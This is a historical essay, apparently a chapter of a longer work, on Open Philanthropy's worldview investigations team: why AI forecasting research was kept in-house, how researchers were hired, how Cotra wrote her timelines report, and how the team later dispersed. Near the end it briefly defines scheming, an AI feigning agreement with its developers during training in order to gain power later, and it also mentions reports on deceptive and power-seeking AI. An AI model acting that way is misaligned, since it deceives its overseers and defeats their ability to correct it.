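
Open Philanthropy could also have divided the work among several specialists, but someone would still have had to combine their answers. Cotra wrote that people will often simply adopt a number from someone who has done a solid study of, say, computer hardware. Intuitions about how much weight each biological anchor deserves are much harder to pass on. So even a funder that buys the facts from specialists has to trust the judgment of whoever weighs the anchors.

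### Keeping the work tied to a decision

Muehlhauser gave a different reason in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*. He wanted researchers who would focus on what mattered for decisions and were not too attached to the academic freedom to follow whatever interested them at the moment.

Academics advance by publishing original work that their peers respect, but a funder may only need to know whether a probability is closer to 1% or 10%. Davidson's intuitive weights are good enough for a rough budget decision, though they might bother a journal's referees.

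Even excellent academic research can answer a slightly different question from the one a donor has. In his essay *Minimal-trust investigations* (November 2021), Karnofsky described investigating bed nets in GiveWell's early years. The standard expert review of the trials had concluded that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect. He read the whole review and many of the trials behind it. In some trials, researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which charities do not do. The most recent trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out.

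The reviewers had summarised the trials, as was their job, but a donor also needed to know whether nets handed out today, without the visits, would work about as well. Karnofsky and his colleagues looked for evidence on how many people use their nets and whether mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide. One set of figures seemed to show that nets reduce malaria, but its compilers had estimated malaria cases partly by assuming that they do. The case for nets held up fairly well, but with more doubt than the usual summary suggests.

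A contract can also tie research to a decision, as it did for Humbird, because the funder can state exactly what it wants to know. Muehlhauser's point is therefore mainly an argument against giving a university a grant and letting its researchers choose what to study.

A funder that commissions research has to know which questions it wants answered before the work starts, and in 2019 Open Philanthropy did not. Its researchers dropped all but one of their first questions within a year. Karnofsky reported in the next review that the same team had moved on to AI's risks and was also updating numbers for the near-termist side, such as the economic value of a year of healthy life. An employer can move people between questions in a week. With contractors, Open Philanthropy would have had to renegotiate each time or pay for reports it no longer wanted. Karnofsky did not make this argument in his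 reviews, but it seems stronger than the ones he and his colleagues did make.

Putting researchers on staff did not guarantee they would stay close to the organisation's decisions. In her October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, published in 2026, Cotra said she had often thought she should try making grants, but was always "drawn away by deeper intellectual projects". She had worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years before making her first grant. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that she had been a more natural grant recipient than grantmaker, and she largely agreed.

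### What Karnofsky wanted to understand

Cotra gave the most direct explanation for keeping the work in-house. She said Karnofsky had "a lot of drive and demand" for figuring out timelines, takeoff speeds and how AI might take over the world, and that he liked to have an answer to the ten best counterarguments, and then to the replies to those answers. She thought that under other leaders, Open Philanthropy probably would not have gone so deep into its own thinking about AI strategy, and that they would have preferred to fund a place like the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, or nowadays Forethought.

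Karnofsky's essay on bed nets helps explain that drive. He used "minimal-trust investigation" to mean setting aside trust in other people and digging into a question until one can keep up with the experts on some narrow part of it. He did not think anyone could do this often, and he estimated that 99% of his own beliefs rest on trust.

For him, the main benefit was learning whom to trust. He would study a small part of a subject closely, look for people who reasoned well about that part, and rely on them for the rest. He had used this method in hiring and management as well as in deciding which scholars to believe. Writing was also central to how he learned. He would take a position long before he felt qualified to, list its weaknesses, and read further mainly to find out whether any were serious enough to make him abandon it.

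These habits suit someone managing researchers in-house better than a client waiting for a report. By the time a commissioned report arrives, its author has made many choices that the client never saw. Cotra reported to Karnofsky and recalled that they spent a lot of time arguing about the substance of her work. He could question an assumption while she was still deciding whether to use it.

Even so, Karnofsky had to trust Carlsmith on neuroscience and Cotra on machine learning. His essay is good evidence of how he liked to think, but only indirect evidence of why he built the research team, because it does not mention the team or the choice between staff and contractors.

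Having researchers nearby also helps with deep disagreements, which in Cotra's experience take a lot of time in person to shift. An employee has a much better chance of convincing the head of the organisation than an institute in another country does. The same access also makes it easier for an employee who is wrong to convince them.

It is hard to know how much to rely on Cotra's guess about other leaders. She knew the organisation very well, and she said leadership's demand for deep research faded somewhat after Karnofsky left, which fits her account. But Alexander Berger was running his own staff research team on near-termist causes by early 2020, and both he and Karnofsky came from GiveWell, which does its own research. A different leader might well have kept some researchers on staff. Cotra only doubted that anyone else would have had them spend years on AI strategy.

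### Who else could have done it?

The Future of Humanity Institute was the most obvious candidate in 2019. Its researchers worked across philosophy, computer science and policy, and Bostrom had helped run the survey of AI scientists that Karnofsky used in 2016. But Open Philanthropy would have had little control over what happened to the project. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in 2024. A long report started in 2019 might have survived the freeze, but the institute would have struggled to build a team around it.

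AI Impacts, a smaller group run by Katja Grace that specialised in forecasting AI, came closest to doing the same kind of work as Open Philanthropy's researchers. In 2016 Grace emailed leading AI scientists a long list of questions about what machines would be able to do and when, and 352 of them answered. Alexander described the result in *Through a Glass Darkly* as a time capsule of expert opinion from just before the field took off. But AI Impacts had only a few people, so it would have had to hire generalists too.

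Open Philanthropy already funded several other candidates. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, worked on philosophy and economics and could have studied how much weight to give future generations, but it had less expertise in computing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology focused on policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had thought about the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone, but it was so convinced of them that a sceptic would probably have dismissed its report.

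None of these groups was a perfect fit, but a large funder can also start a new one. Open Philanthropy had just helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and it could have done something similar for AI forecasting. But Karnofsky hoped for thorough work by 2020, and a new institute would probably have missed that date because it would have had to find a director and then wait for the director to hire. Open Philanthropy's own researchers had late-stage drafts by then, but they did not publish most of the reports until 2020 and 2021, so the speed advantage was smaller than it must have looked at the start.

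### One long report or many short papers

The dispute under Muehlhauser's post about long reports and short papers also bears on the choice to use staff. He thought the most useful analyses often take one to five years of full-time work, and one of his examples was Saif Khan's series of papers on the computer chip supply chain. After five papers, Muehlhauser still could not tell whether Khan was making real progress. By about the eighth, some two years in, he could see that Khan had examined most of the key premises and objections, and that the papers made a strong case for a particular set of policies.

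The commenter who defended shorter papers thought this example supported the opposite conclusion, because many of Khan's early papers were much shorter and each was good enough for him to build on after publication. The commenter argued that researchers normally publish narrow pieces, others criticise them, and a broader understanding develops. On this view, researchers should start with concrete parts of a problem and decide later whether a long report is worth writing.

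In reply, Muehlhauser explained that a series needs a single author or team because they carry over context and tacit knowledge from the earlier papers. For example, they remember which sources proved unreliable or which approach they tried for a month and gave up, and they rarely write all of this down.

His reply is plausible, but he supported it only with his own experience. It is an argument against splitting a question among several contractors, but not against paying one outside team to answer all of it. Muehlhauser's example of a successful series came from a grantee, since Khan did that work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Muehlhauser's list of past worldview investigations also includes Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which is about 90 pages long, below his threshold of 100.

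Muehlhauser and the commenter were closer on early criticism than they seemed. Muehlhauser advised researchers to share "early, scrappy drafts" with people who had done this kind of work before, while the commenter wanted researchers to show finished pieces to everyone. Experienced colleagues will probably give better comments on a rough draft than strangers will. But the author chooses those colleagues, and they may share assumptions that a stranger would question.

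Several people published separate reports as part of Open Philanthropy's timelines research, but because they worked for the same organisation, Cotra could ask Carlsmith about anything he had left out of his.

### Outside help and outside challenges

Open Philanthropy's staff had outside help with the research. Carlsmith consulted experts, academics reviewed Davidson's report, and Cotra had technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI while she was writing her draft. These people improved the reports, but the staff still chose the questions and decided what to do with the advice.

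Open Philanthropy later paid outsiders for this kind of work. *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* records a grant of $188,558 to Epoch, now Epoch AI, for "worldview investigations" related to AI. It uses the name of the in-house programme but does not list any questions. If a researcher costs about $190,000 a year, the grant would have covered one person for one year, the low end of Muehlhauser's range.

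Epoch did not exist in 2019. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.96 million for general support in June 2022, shortly after it started, and another $6.9 million in 2023. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists a further $4.1 million over two years, partly to help forecast advanced AI and its effects on the economy. Including the worldview grant, the total is about $13.2 million. Open Philanthropy was clearly willing to fund a capable outside group once one existed, which suggests that it had relied on staff partly because such groups were scarce. However, Epoch's general support also paid for a lot of data collection that the in-house team had never tried to do.

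A funder that writes the forecasts behind its own priorities has a conflict of interest. Researchers might hesitate to tell their employer that the case for its AI grants was weak. But commissioning the work would not have removed the problem, because a grantee hoping for another grant also has a reason to please the funder, and most of the groups that studied the subject in 2019 already thought it was important. Publishing the reasoning let outsiders check it. The results were also not especially convenient for Open Philanthropy. Davidson's main estimate fell below Karnofsky's 10% threshold, and some later critics complained that Cotra's dates were too late. In the LessWrong thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, for instance, people argued over how badly her 2050 median had aged. A funder looking for reasons to spend more on AI would more likely have erred toward earlier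 dates. The work could still have been biased in a subtler way, by assumptions that staff and their reviewers shared and nobody thought to question.

Open Philanthropy also offered prizes to people who could challenge its beliefs. Schukraft (2022) wrote in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the organisation wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI". The contest replaced a larger one that the FTX Future Fund had started before the fund collapsed. Entrants could write about the chance that someone would develop AGI by January 2043, or about the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070.

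Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six essay prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 each. A panel of its own staff, from both the longtermist and near-termist sides, judged the essays. Two-thirds of the score depended on whether an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts involved. The organisation kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not write for a particular judge.

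The judges already disagreed widely. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe, so an essay with nothing new for one judge might have surprised another.

The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) lists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow as winners of one of the two first prizes. They argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. If investors thought AI would soon make everyone much richer, or kill everyone, they would have less reason to save and long-term interest rates would be high, but rates were not high. David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that there is less than a 1% chance that AI systems will turn out deceptive by default.

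In a comment on the announcement, Schukraft said that the winning essays were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were, which he thought unsurprising in a contest for the best challenges, and that they had not moved the judges' views "a ton". Because the staff were judging challenges to their own beliefs, this result does not show whether they had already considered the best objections or were slow to recognise a good one. The result is also consistent with Muehlhauser's doubts about short papers, since the organisers had warned that they would find it harder to engage with anything over 5,000 words, which is about 17 pages by Muehlhauser's count.

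Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its views came from outside the contest. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in which forecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but it awarded the institute a separate $75,000 prize for the write-up. It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research in December 2022. In 2023, it told newsletter readers that it had commissioned another forecasting tournament, on progress in AI.

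## Hiring and running the team

Open Philanthropy started recruiting researchers before it had announced a worldview investigations team. In February 2018 it advertised for "generalist" research analysts, people who could move between subjects instead of specialising in one. In *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky told prospective applicants that most new analysts would probably try both choosing causes and investigating grants. Open Philanthropy would then give each analyst more of the work they did best.

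### The 2018 recruitment

Luke Muehlhauser led the recruitment, which was one of the organisation's top priorities for the year. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes an unusually long process. Applicants sent a résumé, and those who passed the first screen took three paid work tests from home and then had an interview. The last stage was a three-month in-person trial. Trialists received a salary, health insurance and help with moving, plus three months' severance if they did not get an offer.

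Muehlhauser had feared that such a demanding process would drive good candidates away, but fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew. That figure leaves out anyone who read the advertisement and decided not to apply.

He did not give the total number of applicants, but more than a hundred had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. He looked more closely at the 58 who did best on the work tests. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial, which started in September 2018, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus a fifth applicant who did so well on the tests that it hired them without a trial.

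Nearly all the trialists worked on the same large evaluation of the farm animal welfare programme, along with at least one project closer to what they might specialise in. Joseph Carlsmith, one of the trialists, recalled in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had investigated the organisation's early grants for campaigns against caging hens and been "floored" by how much good they appeared, from the numbers, to have done.

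The trial was expensive. Twelve people for three months comes to 36 months of salary, and severance for the eight who weren't kept on would add at most 24 more. Finding four analysts therefore took as much as 60 months of pay, or 15 months each, not counting the time of the staff who ran the trial.

Even then, the hiring committee usually couldn't tell who would be good at the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted it could find out in less than four to six weeks. This was difficult partly because Open Philanthropy had not done much of the work before. It wanted analysts to examine the main premises behind its choice of causes, but was still working out what that involved and had no finished examples to show them.

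The work tests had problems too. Some of the tests came from GiveWell, which had refined them over several years. These seemed fair and reliable but not very similar to the job. A new test, which simulated evaluating a grant, was closer to the job but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas.

Personal connections mattered in recruiting. Of the 58 people who did best on the tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach. Muehlhauser thought that about a quarter of the 58, and three of the five people hired, might not have applied without personal encouragement.

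Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that his views on AI came from an echo chamber. Applicants from the same networks were more likely to share those views, which was awkward for a team meant to test the organisation's beliefs. The organisation graded work tests blind to reduce bias, but that could not change who applied. Muehlhauser also regretted that the applicants were less diverse than he had wanted, despite efforts to reach people from underrepresented backgrounds.

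Open Philanthropy did not repeat a trial of this size. The trialists found it more stressful than the organisers had realised, and without good training materials or examples it was unclear how anyone would judge their work. Muehlhauser blamed the organisation's limited ability to assess and train people more than any shortage of talent, and suspected that several people it turned down could excel there later. Open Philanthropy planned to try out far fewer people each year and tailor each trial to the person. In 2019 it hired one research analyst, Tom Davidson.

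### Who was on the team

Karnofsky's yearly reviews do not list the team's members. In the review of 2018, he wrote only that Nick Beckstead was leading the work "for now", together with several others. Carlsmith joined the team when he became a full-time employee at the start of 2019 and "eventually" led it, but he did not say when he took over.

A staff announcement from April 2019 gives some idea of what the new analysts did first. Levine (2019), in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*, introduced four research analysts who had started in September 2018, the month the trial began:

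- Carlsmith was investigating how quickly the most advanced AI systems would improve.
- Kathleen Finlinson, who had been a doctoral student in applied mathematics, was studying how much better hardware had contributed to past progress in AI.
- Bastian Stern, a philosopher and former investment analyst working as a contractor, was looking into whether interstellar colonisation would ever be feasible.
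- Jacob Trefethen, who had co-founded a video app, was trying to estimate the social value of innovation.

Levine did not say which of them belonged to the worldview investigations team. Two of the projects were about AI progress, but neither appears among the reports Karnofsky later listed as published. The team may have dropped these projects when it narrowed its work to timelines, or the analysts may have used what they learned in other projects. Finlinson found that just collecting historical hardware prices was much harder than anyone had expected.

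Ajeya Cotra was already on staff when she started working on timelines in 2019. She had joined in the summer of 2016 after studying at Berkeley, and had built quantitative models for several causes. Karnofsky counted her report as part of the team's work, but he was her manager and she also had other duties. By the spring of 2021 she was spending about a third of her time on matters such as hiring, promotions and pay.

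Davidson started in January 2020. He had studied physics and philosophy, taught science at a British school and worked as a data scientist. Open Philanthropy described his job as assessing arguments that transformative AI might come relatively soon, to help it decide how much capital to give AI risk compared with other causes. Of the people introduced in these announcements, Davidson had the assignment closest to the team's original purpose.

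David Roodman is better described as a contributor than as a team member. He was a senior adviser with a long career in economic research, and had moved from GiveWell to Open Philanthropy in 2018. In the review of 2020, Karnofsky listed Roodman's report on economic growth separately from the three by Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson, but in 2025 Carlsmith included Roodman's report in the research that "our efforts produced".

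Four people wrote the main reports of 2020 and early 2021, and only Carlsmith is known to have joined through the large trial. That recruitment expanded Open Philanthropy's research staff but did much less to fill this team.

### How Cotra wrote her report

Carlsmith remembered an early meeting about the team's purpose. The team wanted to explain Open Philanthropy's views on AI so that a thoughtful person who did not trust its staff or advisers could understand them, and then either agree or explain where they were wrong. One model for this was GiveWell's published analysis of bed nets. The team knew most readers would never study the reports closely, but wanted them to be able to check parts for themselves.

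That standard is hard to meet for questions that cross several fields. Cotra, for example, tried to meet it in her timelines report, which was her main job while she worked on it.

She began in about May 2019, three months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. Several years of conversations with Karnofsky and the organisation's technical advisers had given her the impression that many of the advisers accepted the same fairly simple argument. If an AI model about the size of a human brain would be transformative, one could estimate the computation needed to train it, and developers would be able to afford that much within a couple of decades.

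When Cotra looked into the argument, she found that the advisers believed different versions of it. Even people who agreed on the size of the model disagreed about how much computation it would take to train. She turned these competing hypotheses into the report's biological anchors. Writing the argument down uncovered a disagreement that years of conversation had not made clear to her. It also made her more sceptical of early dates, since some versions required far more computation than others.

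She had a degree in computer science but had not done particularly technical work since joining Open Philanthropy, so she had to learn about current machine learning as she went, by reading about the latest research and talking to people doing it. She took her central estimate of the brain's computing power from Carlsmith rather than trying to become an expert on the brain as well.

Several people who read an early draft commented that she had given too little weight to the possibility that a model could learn from quick feedback. She raised that weight, which made earlier dates more likely. Some of these readers expected transformative AI to take a long time, so they were not simply pushing her towards their own forecasts.

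Cotra spent most of her effort on the structure of the forecast and left many of the inputs rough. This was sensible because her estimates of the computation needed for training covered about 22 orders of magnitude. If she had spent months improving her estimate of hardware prices and found it was off by a factor of two, the correction would have been less than a third of one order of magnitude and would hardly have narrowed the range.

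She extrapolated progress in algorithms from two existing papers. After the report came out, Open Philanthropy worked with a grantee who was collecting better data. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a May 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she suggested that people who wanted to do similar research start with one of the questions she had left open, such as the future of hardware or algorithms.

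Cotra finished most of the work in July 2020, a month after OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. After an internal review, she posted the draft on LessWrong in September. She told readers that she had not yet fully incorporated the feedback received since July.

She also asked people not to share it widely in a superficial way, such as by posting its main charts on social media. Some people she had consulted worried that publicity would encourage others to build more powerful AI. She was not convinced that this risk outweighed the benefits of informing people, but she respected the judgment of those who had asked her to be cautious. Neither her manager nor the organisation had asked her to do so.

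This made it harder to reach the distrustful outsider the team had in mind. Anyone could open the draft, but Cotra guessed in early 2021 that very few people outside effective altruism and AI alignment had heard of it. Open Philanthropy planned a separate project to seek more outside opinions on timelines. Until then, most people commenting on her report would already be interested in the dangers of AI.

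Cotra told Filan that the understanding of machine learning she gained while writing the report, and the researchers she met, were very helpful when she began looking for promising safety research to fund. The report's content was much less useful for that. If Open Philanthropy had bought the report from a contractor, the contractor would have kept much of the benefit of writing it.

### Knowing when to stop

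Cotra found parts of the work demoralising. She wrote in her question-and-answer thread that "deeply satisfying answers are functionally impossible" and that it was "extremely unclear when something is 'done.'" A researcher could easily spend much longer on a project than planned and still reach a subjective answer that others could reject.

Cotra thought she would do better if she worried less about looking stupid to experts, for example by missing an objection or not knowing a technical detail. She would then decide more sensibly when a question deserved more research, and write without agonising over every caveat. The team's high standard of openness probably made this harder, since a researcher who expects strangers to check any part of a report has reason to keep working on all of it. By early 2021 she had become better at leaving smaller questions alone and looking for shortcuts to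 the main answer.

In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Muehlhauser described wanting researchers who work quickly and avoid "rabbit holes" that are unlikely to change the approximate answer. He also wanted them to be able to break a vague question into its most important parts and define its terms usefully. They needed enough mathematical ability to learn subjects such as growth theory fairly quickly, and they had to explain their reasoning openly and give well-calibrated probabilities. Someone is well calibrated if, for instance, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

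His 2019 advice to future applicants already included some of this. He suggested that they practise explaining complicated topics, making rough numerical estimates and calibrating their judgments. Breaking up a vague question is harder to practise, or to test in a few hours, because whoever writes the test has usually broken the question up already. This may be one reason the hiring committee needed two months to judge its trialists.

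Cotra's experience also suggests that exercises have limits. She thought most of her important mistakes came from poor reasoning rather than missing facts, but she did little deliberate practice and improved almost entirely by doing her job. She acknowledged that other people learn well from exercises. If many researchers learn as she did, though, an organisation can train them only as fast as it can provide long projects and supervisors.

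### What the team planned and what it delivered

The team's output came close to its yearly goals, but its growth did not:

| Year | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fairly thorough write-ups of one or two key beliefs | Three late-stage drafts, all about one belief |
| 2019 | A plan for starting to expand the team and its process | "Relatively modest progress" and one new hire |
| 2020 | Finish the three drafts | Three public reports, including Cotra's, which was still a draft |
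| 2021 | Publish at least two more reports on transformative AI | Davidson's report on explosive growth and Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI |

In the review of 2019, Karnofsky admitted that the work had been "significantly more challenging than expected (and we expected it to be challenging)". The three drafts were unfinished, though he thought they could be done within months. He did not name them, so they may not be the same three reports he listed a year later. Davidson had just arrived, and his first report did not come out until March 2021.

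Muehlhauser later estimated that a thorough analysis takes one to five years of full-time work, which helps explain the delays. At that rate, three analyses would take one researcher three to 15 years, or three researchers one to five years. Cotra spent about 14 months on her draft, near the low end of the estimate, and still had feedback to work through when she posted it.

By early 2020 the team had learned to define its assignments better, but Karnofsky still called the research "a very hard area to hire for", which made it difficult to speed up the work by adding people.

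### The project that stalled

Alongside worldview investigations, Open Philanthropy launched another research function, impact evaluation, to find out what its past grants had achieved. Grantmaking staff already reviewed their own results in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but Open Philanthropy wanted a more independent check. Morgan Davis led this work after handing over operations to Beth Jones.

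Karnofsky set very similar goals for the two functions. He hoped that by 2020 impact evaluation would provide a much better idea of what one or two sets of grants had accomplished, and a plan for expanding the team. He warned that finding a good approach for either could take "substantial time and experimentation".

A year later, the impact evaluation staff had completed one major case study and were working on several smaller ones. They understood the grants in criminal justice and animal welfare better, but had no reliable method they could repeat. Much of their evidence came from frank conversations with grantees and others in those fields, so they could not publish it. Karnofsky's modest goal for 2020 was to improve the process enough to write a job description for new staff.

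Instead, Open Philanthropy "temporarily deprioritized" the work that year. Karnofsky attributed this to staff changes and to a decision to put more effort into choosing causes and finding new ones. He did not say who had left or moved, or compare this work with worldview investigations.

The AI research and the impact evaluation differed in ways that may have mattered. The AI researchers could publish their reports and get comments from outsiders, while the evaluators had little they could show anyone. Research on timelines also directly informed the choice between causes, the organisation's priority, whereas a study of old grants mostly helps a funder improve existing programmes. Grants meant to prevent an AI catastrophe decades later would have been especially hard to evaluate because there was no result to measure yet. Karnofsky intended to resume impact evaluation eventually but did not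 expect significant progress in 2021.

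## How the team dispersed

The AI research outlasted the impact evaluation project, but most of the people who had led the worldview investigations or written the main reports moved to other work, one by one, between late 2021 and early 2026.

| Person | Part in the research | Change of job | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | First led the team | November 2021 | Chief executive of the FTX Foundation |
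| Ajeya Cotra | Wrote the biological anchors report | Began making grants in late 2022, left after October 2025 | METR |
| Holden Karnofsky | Started the research function | On leave from 8 March 2023, left on 29 April 2024 | Carnegie Endowment, later Anthropic |
| Tom Davidson | Wrote reports on timelines, growth and takeoff | Early 2025 | Forethought |
| Lukas Finnveden | Later member of the team | Summer 2025 | Redwood Research |
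| Joseph Carlsmith | Later led the team | 31 October 2025 | Anthropic |

### The departures

Beckstead went from advising one large donor at Open Philanthropy to running another, the FTX Foundation's Future Fund. He ran it until FTX collapsed in November 2022, when the fund's whole team resigned. He later led policy work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and founded the Secure AI Project. The month he left Open Philanthropy comes from a short biography, EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead*. In his own career summary, *About Me* (2025), he lists the same jobs but does not say when or why he left.

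Luke Muehlhauser was never clearly a member of the team, although his report on consciousness was its main precedent. He was already leading grantmaking on AI governance by 2021, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy described him as head of a separate AI governance and policy team. He switched before Karnofsky stepped back, but the exact date is unclear.

Karnofsky left in stages. In February 2023 he announced a leave of about three months, possibly longer, to work on safety standards under which AI companies would agree not to build or release systems that a systematic evaluation had found too risky. Karnofsky (2023), in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, gave two reasons. He considered transformative AI within the decade "too likely for my comfort", though not more likely than not, and thought he might be more useful working on safety directly than making grants. He also preferred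 helping to build several organisations to running one indefinitely.

Since 2018, he had been discussing with Alexander Berger, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz how Open Philanthropy could run without him. He was therefore preparing to hand over the organisation at about the time he set up a research team that relied heavily on his interest in its questions.

In July 2023 Berger became sole chief executive, and Karnofsky stayed on as director of AI strategy. The following April, Berger (2024) announced in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* that Karnofsky was moving to Carnegie, a foreign policy research institute. Karnofsky wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving because he no longer had much to do with grants but people might think he did. That was a particular problem because his wife was president of a major AI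 company. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. He has since left Carnegie and joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

Davidson's and Finnveden's dates come from footnotes in Carlsmith's farewell post, which does not give their reasons for leaving. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* also lists time at the British government's AI Security Institute, without dates.

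Carlsmith said he went to Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave, and thought this might be the most useful thing he could do. He also wanted to see up close how a company develops AI, after years of writing about it from a distance. He had serious reservations, since he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thought no company had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. He and Anthropic agreed that he could keep writing freely about AI, but that the company would have to approve anything about his work there.

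David Roodman, who had contributed from outside the team, kept working on economics at Open Philanthropy, including a study of the returns to education in Indonesia that Berger listed in his review of 2022. The review does not mention Roodman leaving, and it is unclear whether or when he did.

### Did the team ever close?

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have announced that it was closing the team. Karnofsky and Berger's review of 2021 still had a separate section on worldview investigations. The section listed finished work but set no goals for the next year, although the review set goals for grants, new causes and hiring. In the next year's review, Berger dropped the section and put Davidson's takeoff report in a general list of publications.

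In September 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) advertised jobs "in all of our Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) cause area teams" and named five teams. Worldview investigations was not among them, possibly only because it was not hiring.

The name remained in use for some time after that. Open Philanthropy's staff page for Joe Carlsmith listed his unit as "Global Catastrophic Risks Worldview Investigations". It also listed his work on scheming, in which an AI system pretends during training to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. He published his report on scheming in 2023, so the page probably dates from the end of that year or later.

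Carlsmith, Davidson and Finnveden were all still at Open Philanthropy at the start of 2025 or shortly before. When Carlsmith left, he described the team's history without mentioning a closure or a successor. Most likely the team ended because its members left, not because anyone decided to close it. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving eighteen days after Carlsmith's last day.

### Cotra's first grants

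Cotra gave the fullest account of moving from research to grantmaking in her October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She had not planned the move. When FTX collapsed, hundreds of people lost grants its foundation had promised them, or feared they would have to return money they had already received. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for help and needed extra staff to assess the applications. Cotra, who had never led a grant before, made roughly 50 in about six weeks.

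Cotra's applicants were mostly academics and researchers at non-profits. Many worked on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a neural network) or adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). These seemed like reasonable bets, but she could not trace how a given project would lead to a usable technique, or how that technique would help prevent AI systems from taking power.

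She thought Open Philanthropy's technical grants had long had this weakness, and that most decisions between 2015 and 2022 had relied on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." That had put her off joining the programme, even though she was one of the few people outside it who thought about technical safety.

By this time the programme had no leader. Everyone who had worked on it had left, and the FTX Foundation had hired some of those who knew how to judge its grants. The foundation's collapse then brought Open Philanthropy many more applicants. Cotra decided to take the programme on, and by October 2023 she was leading it.

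### Grants based on an inside view

Cotra wanted grants to rest on an *inside view*, a judgment based on one's own understanding of how something works rather than on deference or base rates. She took this standard from her research, where after months on a question such as AI timelines, she could usually anticipate the objections of people more or less worried than she was and discuss them at length. If someone pointed out that interpretability had not achieved much in four years, she wanted a better answer than that a funder should support a range of things.

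She also gave the case against her approach. Forming such views takes a long time, and the money goes unspent in the meantime. In the end, a grantmaker will probably find reasonable people on both sides and decide to spread the money among them. Relying on advisers and spreading the money from the start would be much quicker.

She answered that doing the research changes the details of a grant. A grantmaker who understands a problem can help a researcher find the most useful version of an idea, and can propose projects nobody has applied to do. She thought there were other benefits, but admitted that she might not be able to defend them well.

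In practice she compromised. She used the usual rules of thumb to decide fairly quickly on renewals and on requests from people Open Philanthropy already knew. She kept the higher standard for one new programme that funded benchmarks for AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks over many steps instead of only answering questions. In late 2023 it was very uncertain how soon agents would become useful, and good tests could give early warning.

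Her request for proposals was much narrower than the organisation's earlier ones on technical safety. It described the properties of a good benchmark and gave examples of better and worse ones. The application form asked for the details she needed to judge whether a test was informative. Above all, she wanted tasks that were far harder and more realistic than those in existing tests. She warned applicants that tasks they considered hard enough probably were not.

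Open Philanthropy granted $25 million through this programme and $2–3 million through a broader one for surveys, controlled trials and other evidence about AI's effects.

Cotra was fairly happy with the result, though she acknowledged a sceptic could say that with less effort she might have funded twice as much, across ten fields. If the sceptic is right, a quick programme would have spent $50 million, whereas the careful one spent $25 million and left $25 million for later. If the saved money eventually does half as much good per dollar as the quick grants would have done, the benchmark grants have to do 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the quick grants to break even. Nobody has measured whether they did. But Cotra did pick an important question, since by 2026 progress in agents was one of Coefficient Giving's reasons for expecting transformative AI soon.

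### From sabbatical to METR

Karnofsky, Cotra's manager, stepped back just as she was taking on the technical programme. She wrote a long memo arguing for grants based on understanding and hoped the remaining leaders would debate it with her. They had many other priorities and knew less about AI. They were somewhat sceptical but let her try.

She found this lonely. She tried to build a team, but it was hard to recruit people for an approach she had not yet fully worked out. She also described herself as a perfectionist who struggled to delegate, and suspected she might have got through the benchmark grants faster alone. She thought the approach had "a lot" to it but was "not a wild success".

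In September 2024 she took four months off. She helped with the first Curve Conference, which brings AI sceptics together with people who worry about AI, and planned to leave Open Philanthropy to write independently. She came back because it was looking for a new director for its work on catastrophic risks, a job Karnofsky used to hold. She thought a newcomer could use an adviser who had no programme of her own to run.

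Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president, became the director. Cotra spent most of 2025 helping her work out what past grants had achieved, what the organisation believed about AI and how those beliefs should shape its strategy.

She liked this much more because, with Oehlsen, she knew that the director needed an answer and would do something with it. Karnofsky had been like an academic supervisor who took a close interest in her project, but the project was "not integrated into a whole". This is her memory of how the two jobs felt, and it does not show that Karnofsky made no use of her reports. But Open Philanthropy had set up the research to inform its decisions, and she wrote its best-known report, yet she felt closer to those decisions after she had stopped writing reports.

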